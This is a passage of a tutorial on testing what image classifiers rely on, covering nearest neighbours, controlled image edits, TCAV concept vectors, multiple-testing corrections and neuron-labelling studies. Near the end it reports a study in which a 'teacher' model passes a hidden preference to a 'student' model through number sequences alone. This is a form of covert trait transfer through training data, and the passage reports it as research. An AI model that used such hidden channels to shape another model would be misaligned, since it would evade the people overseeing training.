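| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Half of the species had no compression in either test, so the whole loss must come from the other half. If the species have similar numbers of test photos, accuracy on the affected half fell by roughly 63 to 72 points. The edit showed that the networks had learned to use traces of compression as a cue. A viewer looking at the prototypes would have seen only similar birds, with no sign of this cue.

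When Hoffmann and colleagues instead gave each training photo a 50% chance of being compressed, accuracy was between 74% and 78% on both kinds of test photo. The similarity scores also became steadier, though the problem didn't disappear completely.

This result also matters when editing photos to test a network. If the developer saves the edited copies as JPEG files but leaves the originals as they are, compression alone could change some labels. The original, the target edit and the control edit should all go through the same software and be saved in the same file format.

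### Testing with concept vectors

Sometimes it is easier to find pictures of a feature than to edit it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a test for this situation called TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. It changes the network's representation instead of the image:

1. The developer collects pictures that show the feature, such as striped objects, and a set of random pictures. In some of their experiments, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures of a feature.
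2. The program runs both sets through the network and records their representations at one layer.
3. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them, pointing towards the pictures with the feature.
4. For each image x in a class, such as zebras, it calculates how the class score would change if the representation moved a tiny distance along v.
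5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the class score would rise.

Write f(x) for the representation of image x and h for the calculation that turns a representation into the class score. The sensitivity in step 4 is a directional derivative:

S(x) = limit of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε as ε approaches 0 = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the class score changes with each number in the representation. If five zebra photos have sensitivities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3, four are positive, so the TCAV score is 4/5 = 0.8.

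The method can distinguish the ball network from the grass network, even though they have identical nearest neighbours. Suppose the average representation is (8, 6) for pictures with balls and (2, 6) for random pictures. A simple way to get a concept vector is to subtract the second average from the first, which gives (6, 0), or (1, 0) after scaling to length 1. The gradient of the football score is (1, 0) in the ball network and (0, 1) in the grass network. The sensitivity to the ball and the TCAV score are therefore both 1 in the ball network and both 0 in the grass network.

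A random set of pictures also produces a vector, so a single score could be meaningless. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Suppose five runs give scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.9. Their average is 0.88 and its standard error is 0.0255, so t = (0.88 − 0.5) / 0.0255 = 14.9. The p-value is about 0.0001, below the corrected threshold of 0.025.

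With 500 runs, however, even an average of 0.52 could be highly significant, although it would mean that the feature raised the score for barely more than half of the images. Every run also uses the same pictures of the feature and changes only the random ones, so the p-value doesn't reflect how the result might change with 30 different pictures of balls.

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers. Some results matched common sense, such as the importance of red for fire engines and stripes for zebras.

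### What the vector stands for

A concept vector is named after a feature its example pictures share, but the pictures may share other features too. Suppose all the ball pictures show football pitches, so their average representation is (8, 9). Subtracting the random pictures' average of (2, 6) gives (6, 3), or (0.89, 0.45) after scaling. The grass network now has a sensitivity of 0.45 to the supposed ball vector, and its TCAV score is 1. Repeating the test with new random pictures wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the ball pictures would still contain the same grass.

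Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call this entanglement in *Explaining Explainability*. They describe two other properties that can make TCAV misleading. Vectors for the same feature at different layers can have different effects on the output, and a vector can depend on where the feature appears in the picture. For example, a vector trained on objects with stripes on the right may represent "stripes on the right" rather than stripes in general. They recommend testing several layers and checking how the vectors of related features overlap and whether position matters.

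Better comparison pictures can reduce entanglement. If the developer replaces the random pictures with empty football pitches that average (0, 9), the difference from the ball pictures is (8, 0). The vector is then (1, 0) again, and the grass network's sensitivity drops to zero. Kim and colleagues proposed a similar approach for related features, training the classifier to separate two named sets, such as dotted and striped textures. Nicolson and colleagues re-examined the use of concept vectors in skin-cancer diagnosis and found that changing the comparison pictures could substantially alter what a vector meant, and that entangled features made some explanations impossible to interpret.

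Another check is to sort other images by cosine similarity to the vector and look at the top ones. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", and the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits in the CEO pictures. Sorting this way can expose an unintended association, but the results are as ambiguous as any other set of similar pictures.

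### Why the scores vary

The vector and the TCAV score vary between runs because the random pictures do. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that someone could get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They measured a vector's variability by adding up the variances of its numbers. They found, both mathematically and in experiments on images, tables and text, that this total falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so using ten times as many random pictures reduces it to about a tenth.

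The TCAV score often doesn't improve in the same way, and in many of the experiments its variance levelled off after an initial decline. This can happen with the grass network if the ball pictures have an average green number of 6, the same as the whole collection from which the random pictures come. In one run the random pictures might average 5.9, making the sensitivity slightly positive and the TCAV score 1. In the next they might average 6.1, making the sensitivity slightly negative and the score 0. With a hundred times as many random pictures, the averages might be 5.99 and 6.01, but the score would still jump between 1 and 0.

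The example is extreme because it uses the penultimate layer, where the final layer's fixed weights give every image the same sensitivity. At earlier layers, the sensitivity usually varies between images, and it changes sign only for images where it is near zero, which Wenkmann and Garreau call borderline points. For a stable score, they recommend averaging several runs with a modest number of random pictures each, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. For a stable vector, they recommend one run with as many random pictures as possible.

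In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute the advice to divide the pictures between runs, because each vector then comes from fewer pictures and is noisier. If an image's sensitivity is two standard errors above zero when all the pictures are used in one run, a single vector would have the correct sign 97.7% of the time. If the same pictures are split between five runs, each vector has the correct sign only 81.4% of the time, so the average of the five runs tends to understate the effect.

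Their alternative keeps all the pictures together and replaces the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one. For each of the m images in a class, the program divides the sensitivity S by its standard error τ to get t = S/τ. The score is then

[Φ(κt₁) + Φ(κt₂) + … + Φ(κtₘ)] / m

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and κ controls how sharp the vote is. An image far from zero still gets a vote near 0 or 1, but a borderline image gets about 0.5.

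Suppose five images have t values of 3, 2, 0.1, −0.1 and −2. With κ = 1, the votes are 0.999, 0.977, 0.540, 0.460 and 0.023, and both the gradual score and the ordinary TCAV score are 0.60. If new random pictures change the third value from 0.1 to −0.1, the ordinary score drops to 0.40 and the gradual score to 0.58.

Schnoor and colleagues suggest two settings. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed noise and no prior preference for either sign. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as an average over s runs, with no larger variance. For a neutral image and five runs, the variances under their model are:

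| Method | Variance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV | 0.25 |
| Average of five runs | 0.05 |
| Gradual vote, κ = 1 | 0.083 |
| Gradual vote, κ = 1/2 | 0.032 |

In experiments with ten bird species and ten attributes, the setting that matches the average of several runs had the lowest variance, and ordinary TCAV had the highest. The ranking of the attributes hardly changed, so the main benefit is a more reproducible score with a clearer meaning.

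A stable score can still measure the wrong feature. In the bird data, some attributes are more common in certain species, so a vector for an attribute may partly represent the species. Schnoor and colleagues compared such vectors with ones that weighted every species equally, and found that the scores could differ considerably. They state that smoothing the votes can't remove this confounding.

### When image edits and concept vectors disagree

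An image edit assumes that the developer has changed the named feature and little else. TCAV assumes that the vector represents the feature and that a tiny step along it says something useful about the prediction. Even when the vector is perfect, a tiny step and a complete removal can give different answers. The following invented networks all predict "football" when the score is above 5, and the query is again (8, 7):

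| Football score | Sensitivity to the ball | Label after removing the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Ball number | 1 | swimming |
| Ball number, up to a maximum of 6 | 0 | swimming |
| Green number plus 0.01 × ball number | 0.01 | football |
| Larger of the ball and green numbers | 1 | football |

In the second network, the ball is responsible for the label, but TCAV would miss it because the score is already at its maximum and making the ball slightly more visible doesn't raise it. In the third, the ball has a negligible effect, but TCAV counts it fully because its sensitivity is positive. In the fourth, the score depends on the ball, but the grass alone would keep the label if the ball disappeared.

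In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that sensitivity methods don't establish whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for the output. Their method completely erases features from the representation to find the smallest sets whose removal changes the label, and the smallest sets that preserve it when every other listed feature is erased. In the fourth network, this would show that either the ball or the grass is enough for "football", and that the label changes only when both are erased.

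For some photos of ships, keeping only "harbour" was enough to preserve the label. This could mean that the network recognises ships by their surroundings, but the vector for "harbour" may also represent ships. The concept vectors came from written descriptions, through a model that relates pictures to text, and ships and harbours often appear together. Canizales and colleagues also note that erasing one feature can alter others in practice.

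Erasure is a stronger test than sensitivity because it removes the feature and checks the output. But both methods change numbers inside the network, and the altered numbers may not correspond to any possible photo. If the developer edits the image instead, they can see what changed, ask other people whether anything else did, and run the edited image through the whole network. A TCAV score describes a whole class, so a score of 0.8 for zebras doesn't show whether stripes caused the label of one particular zebra.

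TCAV is still useful for features that are hard to edit, such as dim light or the age of a building. A developer who gets a high TCAV score for dim light could then photograph the same scenes with the lights on and off. If the network's labels don't change, the vector may represent something else that the dim pictures had in common, or the effect of dim light may be too small to change them.

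## How can exploration and testing be combined?

In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), Stock and Cissé reported that a ResNet, a widely used image classifier, labelled a photo of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium "basketball". They suspected that the network associated basketball with Black people. They had picked out test photos that the network treated as typical of the basketball class, and others that those typical photos represented poorly. About 78% of the typical photos showed at least one Black person and 44% showed at least one white person. For the poorly represented photos, the figures were about 20% and 90%.

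In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel used the last hidden layer of a ResNet to find the Obama photo's ten nearest neighbours among the training photos labelled "basketball". Seven showed Black players and three showed white players. The basketballs were similar in colour to the football in the Obama photo and were in the air, often near the top of the picture, so the researchers suspected that the ball mattered. When they cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket". The nearest "racket" photos all showed white tennis players on green lawns, dressed in white and with a hand in the air, much like Obama in the photo.

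Papernot and McDaniel explored the neighbours to form the hypothesis that the ball influenced the label, then tested it by cropping the image. They conclude that the ball contributed to the label in addition to Obama's skin colour, and they acknowledge that this doesn't contradict the earlier finding of bias.

### Skin colour or the ball?

The neighbours are weak evidence about either feature, because the search covered only photos labelled "basketball", and most of those show a ball whatever the network relies on. The seven Black players are also weak evidence. Stock and Cissé describe the balance of races in the basketball photos as even. If each neighbour had an even chance of showing a Black player, seven or more of the ten would do so 17% of the time.

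The crop is more informative. Four simple hypotheses make different predictions about photos that vary in both features:

| Version of the photo | Only the ball matters | Only skin colour matters | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, darker skin | basketball | basketball | basketball | basketball |
| No ball, darker skin | other | basketball | other | basketball |
| Ball, lighter skin | basketball | other | other | basketball |
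| No ball, lighter skin | other | other | other | other |

Papernot and McDaniel tried only the versions in the top two rows. If the crop removed only the ball, the change to "racket" rules out the hypotheses that only skin colour matters and that either feature is enough. It doesn't show whether the network needs only the ball or both the ball and darker skin. Testing that requires the third row, but they never varied skin colour.

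Cropping out the ball also changed the rest of the picture. A ResNet takes pictures of a fixed size, so cropping a photo and enlarging what is left makes the man bigger, moves him in the frame and removes some of the background. Any of these changes might have altered the label. A control crop that kept the ball but changed the framing by the same amount would have helped rule them out.

For a better test, the developer would take many held-out photos of people throwing balls and make all four versions of each without changing the framing. They would fill the gap left by the ball with the background behind it. As controls, they would remove an equally large piece of the stands and recolour an equally large area of clothing.

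Recording the "basketball" score as well as the label makes it possible to measure each effect. Suppose the average scores for the four rows are 9, 4, 7 and 4:

- The ball raises the score by 9 − 4 = 5 with darker skin and 7 − 4 = 3 with lighter skin, or 4 on average.
- Darker skin raises the score by 9 − 7 = 2 with the ball and 4 − 4 = 0 without it, or 1 on average.
- The ball's effect is 5 − 3 = 2 points larger with darker skin.

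In this invented case, the ball matters more than skin colour, but the network is still biased because skin colour affects the score whenever a ball is present. A developer who tested only the ball would find a large effect and could wrongly dismiss the earlier suspicion.

Skin colour is hard to edit cleanly, since an edit can also alter shadows and highlights. The developer could instead photograph several people of each skin tone with the same ball, clothes, pose and background. One person per skin tone wouldn't be enough, because two people differ in many other ways.

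Concept vectors are another way to study skin colour. *Best of both worlds* (2021) contrasts pictures of darker- and lighter-skinned basketball players to try to keep clothing, background and occupation from affecting the vector. The researchers also removed pictures that showed several concepts at once, such as a hoop above a wooden floor.

### A procedure

The same steps work for other networks and features:

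1. Divide the available images into an exploration set and several test batches, keeping near-identical frames together.
2. Look at the nearest neighbours of images in the exploration set, along with random images and neighbours from other classes.
3. Write down each suspected feature, the edit that will change it, the control edit and the predicted result. Also fix the number of test images and the threshold for success.
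4. Run the edits on the first test batch, and compare each target edit with its control.
5. Correct the results for the number of hypotheses.
6. If every hypothesis fails, go back to the neighbours, write down new hypotheses and test them on the next batch.

For the trail classifier, the matches between paths and rock walls might lead to three entries at step 3, one each for colour, texture and the angle of the path's edge. The colour entry could be "recolouring the path will change the label more often than recolouring an equal area of leaves". A developer who writes this down can't later count a change in the score, or a result for only some of the photos, as the predicted success.

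A failed test can also guide the next round of exploration. If recolouring the path changed the label in only a few photos, the developer could look at the neighbours of those photos to see what they have in common. But any pattern they find is a new hypothesis, so it has to be tested on a new batch. Each round adds another chance of a false success. With a 5% chance in each of three independent rounds, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Dividing the 5% between the rounds in advance keeps the total at most 5%.

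### Why the test needs new images

Suppose a developer notices 20 features, none of which affects the label more than its control does. For each feature, they apply the target edit and the control edit separately to the exploration photos, and find ten photos where only one of the two edits changes the label. These ten photos count in the paired test. In each of them, the target edit and the control edit are equally likely to be the one that changes the label.

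The developer then keeps the most impressive feature. A useless feature has a 56/1,024 chance of winning in at least eight of the ten photos. If the 20 results are independent, the chance that at least one feature does so is

1 − (1 − 56/1,024)²⁰ ≈ 68%

On average, the best of the 20 features wins in 7.9 of the 10 photos. If the developer repeats the edits on new photos, the same feature will win in about half of those that count. The first result looked good only because the developer used it to choose the feature.

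Editing the original photo is a valid way to test whether its label depends on a feature, no matter how the developer came to suspect that feature. But the developer needs new images to support a general claim, such as that the network usually relies on balls to recognise basketball.

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) shows that a hypothesis can closely fit the images that suggested it and still fail on others. The study covered the 64 neurons, or output numbers, of one layer in a network that recognises scenes such as kitchens and streets. For each neuron, a program compared images that activated it strongly with images that barely activated it. The program then searched about two million Wikipedia categories for the label that best separated the two groups. "Coverage" is the share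 of these images that the label puts in the correct group.

The researchers then searched Google Images for each label and ran the results through the network:

| Suggested label | Coverage on the original images | New images of the label that activate the neuron | Other new images that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| Building | 0.997 | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Dishcloth and toaster | 0.999 | 16.0% | 39.1% |
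| Plank and casserole | 0.998 | 3.8% | 3.9% |

Coverage was above 0.96 for every neuron that responded to any image, so it didn't help tell good labels from bad ones. The change of image source may explain some of the failures, since the neuron for crosswalks often failed to respond to computer-generated pictures of them. But the images for "dishcloth and toaster" did worse than those for other labels from the same source, which is hard to explain if the label was right.

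Dalal and colleagues considered a label confirmed if at least 80% of its new images activated the neuron, and twenty labels passed. This rule ignores how often other images activate the neuron, so "building" passed even though 72% of the other images activated that neuron too.

### Correcting for the number of hypotheses

The researchers had reserved a fifth of the Google images for a final statistical test of the 20 confirmed labels. For 19 of them, all except "building", activation was significantly higher on the label's images than on the others (p < 0.05).

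If none of the labels were right, 20 tests at that threshold would still produce one false success on average. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Seventeen of the printed p-values are below 0.00001 and still pass. "Footboard and chain" (0.0049) and "slope" (0.0209) now fail, and "building" (0.0995) had already failed at 0.05.

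Holm's method gives the same protection but rejects fewer true hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first failure. After the 17 smallest p-values have passed, three remain:

| Label | p-value | Holm's threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footboard and chain | 0.0049 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | passes |
| Slope | 0.0209 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | passes |
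| Building | 0.0995 | 0.05/1 = 0.0500 | fails |

Holm's method therefore keeps all 19. However, the printed p-values cover only differences in the expected direction. Doubling them to cover both directions gives about 0.042 for "slope", so "slope" fails and 18 remain.

The researchers correct for 20 tests rather than 64 because they used separate images to choose the 20 labels. If they had chosen the labels by their results on the reserved images, they would have had to correct for every label they tried.

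A small p-value doesn't mean that a label is precise. The neuron labelled "lid and soap dispenser" responded to all the reserved images of those objects, but also to 80% of the others. These tests also measure only what activates a neuron, so they don't show whether lids or crosswalks affect the predicted scene.

### Neighbours beside an editor

Some tools let people explore and test in the same window. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a network that sorts single heartbeats into normal beats and three kinds of irregular beat. The tool displays a beat's 50 nearest neighbours from the training set, with a chart of their labels and a plot of their curves overlaid. The majority label among these neighbours is the prediction. Users can stretch, compress, amplify or dampen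 all or any part of the beat, and the tool then shows the edited beat's neighbours in a new row. The researchers chose these four edits with a cardiologist.

Eleven physicians and three medical students tried the tool. They also used a version without the editor, and another display that highlighted the parts of the beat most important to the prediction. Each person saw 12 beats per version, four of them with wrong predictions. The average share of predictions they agreed with was:

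| Prediction | Highlighting | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

People shown highlighting accepted wrong predictions more often than correct ones. Seven of the 14 first leaned towards the correct answer and then persuaded themselves it was wrong. Neighbours made people more cautious about wrong predictions, though they often asked for more information instead of rejecting the label.

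The editor made almost no difference to these figures. Everyone used it last, so practice or tiredness could have hidden an effect. Agreement is also a poor measure of how well an editor serves its purpose of helping people find out what the prediction depends on.

Ten participants used the editor to test hypotheses. One saw a beat whose neighbours were mostly "ventricular ectopic", a type of early beat. This participant guessed that the network was responding to the beat's narrowness and predicted that stretching it would make the network classify it as normal. After the beat was stretched, its neighbours shifted towards "normal", and the participant became more confident in the original label.

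This test lacks a control, such as an equally strong edit that left the width alone. That edit might have had the same effect, because normal beats make up 89% of the data, and Suresh and colleagues report that edits often moved the neighbours towards "normal" when participants had expected another class. The medical reasoning is also doubtful. This participant took narrowness as a sign of a ventricular beat, while another said, in line with standard teaching, that the main spike of such a beat should be broad. A doctor who correctly predicts how the network will respond can therefore become more confident for a bad reason.

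Suresh and colleagues made a similar tool for drawings. When someone erased the inner rings of an onion, the neighbours became almost all blueberries, and the researchers suggest that the network had learned to associate inner circles with onions. It would have been useful to compare this with erasing an equal length of line from the outer edge, and to test more than one drawing of an onion.

Some participants couldn't think of anything to test, especially the students, who said they didn't know enough. The researchers suggest having a program propose small edits that change the output most, so that people can choose the ones that make medical sense.

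### Checking the name of a neuron

A program can also carry out both steps. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, describe one for single neurons in the penultimate layer:

1. It keeps only neurons with a clear preference, meaning that the 99th percentile of their activation is at least about ten times the median.
2. For each of these, it takes the 20 images that activate the neuron most, crops them to the most active region and groups similar crops.
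3. A model that relates pictures to text chooses the two best descriptions of each group from a fixed list.
4. An image generator draws new pictures from each description.
5. The program calculates the activation rate, the share of the new pictures that activate the neuron more than 99% of ordinary images do.

One neuron's top images suggested two descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26% for the beards and 98% for the coat, so the program selects the coat.

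A rate of 26% is still far above the 1% for ordinary images. Perhaps some of the generated animals with beards also had curly coats. The pictures of curly coats presumably showed whole animals, so the neuron might respond to a type of face that goes with such coats. The method has no controls that would help separate these possibilities, such as pictures of the same animals with smooth coats or of curly wool without an animal.

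For a ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the earlier methods. However, their program discards every description with a rate below the initial average and recalculates the average from the rest. For example, rates of 98%, 90%, 50% and 26% average 66%, and dropping the lower two raises the average to 94% without improving any description.

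Without this verification step, the average was 72.9%, which is fairer to compare with 57.9% but is still raised by leaving out neurons with no clear preference. The researchers could generate another batch of pictures to measure how good the surviving descriptions are, because using the same pictures to select and score descriptions can favour those that did well by chance.

The test also depends on the generator. The average was 75.5% for a network trained on satellite images, compared with 84.4% for one trained on images of ordinary places. The generated pictures differed from real satellite images in perspective and texture, so a low rate could result from either a wrong description or a poorly generated picture.

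To see whether a neuron affects predictions, Ji and colleagues switched off one that responded mainly to cats' eyes. Accuracy fell mostly on cats and related animals. This links the neuron to those classes, but editing the eyes in photos of cats would test more directly whether the network needs them.

### Adding a suspected cause

Researchers can also use neighbours to measure the result of a test. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, did this with a model that processes both text and images. They instructed a copy of the model, the "teacher", to love a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy, the "student", on those numbers alone. The student's representations of unrelated images moved towards photos of the teacher's favourite animal.

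To measure this with neighbours, the researchers took 100 pictures of scenes and clouds and found the ten nearest photos to each in a pool of 240, containing 60 owls, 60 cats, 60 eagles and 60 other animals. The pool's representations came from the original model and stayed fixed. A student's gain is the share of its neighbours that show its own animal, minus the share that show that same animal for students of the other two animals. If 31% of a cat student's neighbours were cats, compared with 25% for the owl and eagle students, the gain would be six points. Subtracting removes any effect that training on numbers has on all the students alike.

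The average gain was 6.24 points. The researchers suspected that training had added roughly the same vector to the model's internal representations for every input. This idea came from earlier work on language models, not from looking at the neighbours. They estimated the vector by averaging the difference between the student's and the original model's representations over the text parts of the input. Then they added it to the original model's representations of the images, without any training on numbers.

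This produced a gain of 7.65 points, more than the 6.24-point gain they were trying to explain. The rest of the student's change, which varied across the input, caused a loss of 1.11 points by itself. The vector is therefore enough to produce the effect, and the rest doesn't seem to be another source of it.

The extra 1.41 points suggest that the added vector was too strong. Amjith and colleagues note that training changed the model's representations more for text than for images, and they took the vector from text. They report the three neighbour figures without margins of error. They also calculated the vector from inputs that included the same unrelated images, so a new set of scenes would be a stricter test. A random vector of the same length would be a helpful control, like the one they used in a separate experiment on the students' tendency to name their animal when looking at pictures.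 Subtracting the constant vector removed 40% of that tendency, compared with 10% for the random one.

### Which steps need the training set?

Testing doesn't need the training set, but exploration may, depending on the question. Finding wrong labels or near-copies of test photos requires the training images, while finding out what activates a neuron doesn't. For the second task, Ji and colleagues used ImageNet's validation images, which are separate from its training images. Amjith and colleagues couldn't have found neighbouring photos in their students' training data, because it contained only numbers.

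Testing an image feature requires the network, some held-out images and a way to edit them. Training images are a poor choice because the network may have partly memorised their labels. For the trail classifier, a hundred test photos with a target edit and a control edit of each would take about 9 MB, compared with 474 MB for the training photos. The owner could explore while the training set is still available, write down the hypotheses and keep testing them after deleting the set. The heartbeat tool is an exception because its predictions come from a vote of the neighbours, so testing an edit requires the stored representations and labels, though not the original heartbeats.

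The developer may need the training set again to fix the problem. Papernot and McDaniel suggest removing ambiguous training images, or adding new ones, to stop a network from linking skin colour to a sport. To check whether this works, the developer would have to retrain the network on the altered set and repeat the test with the ball and skin colour on photos from an unused batch.
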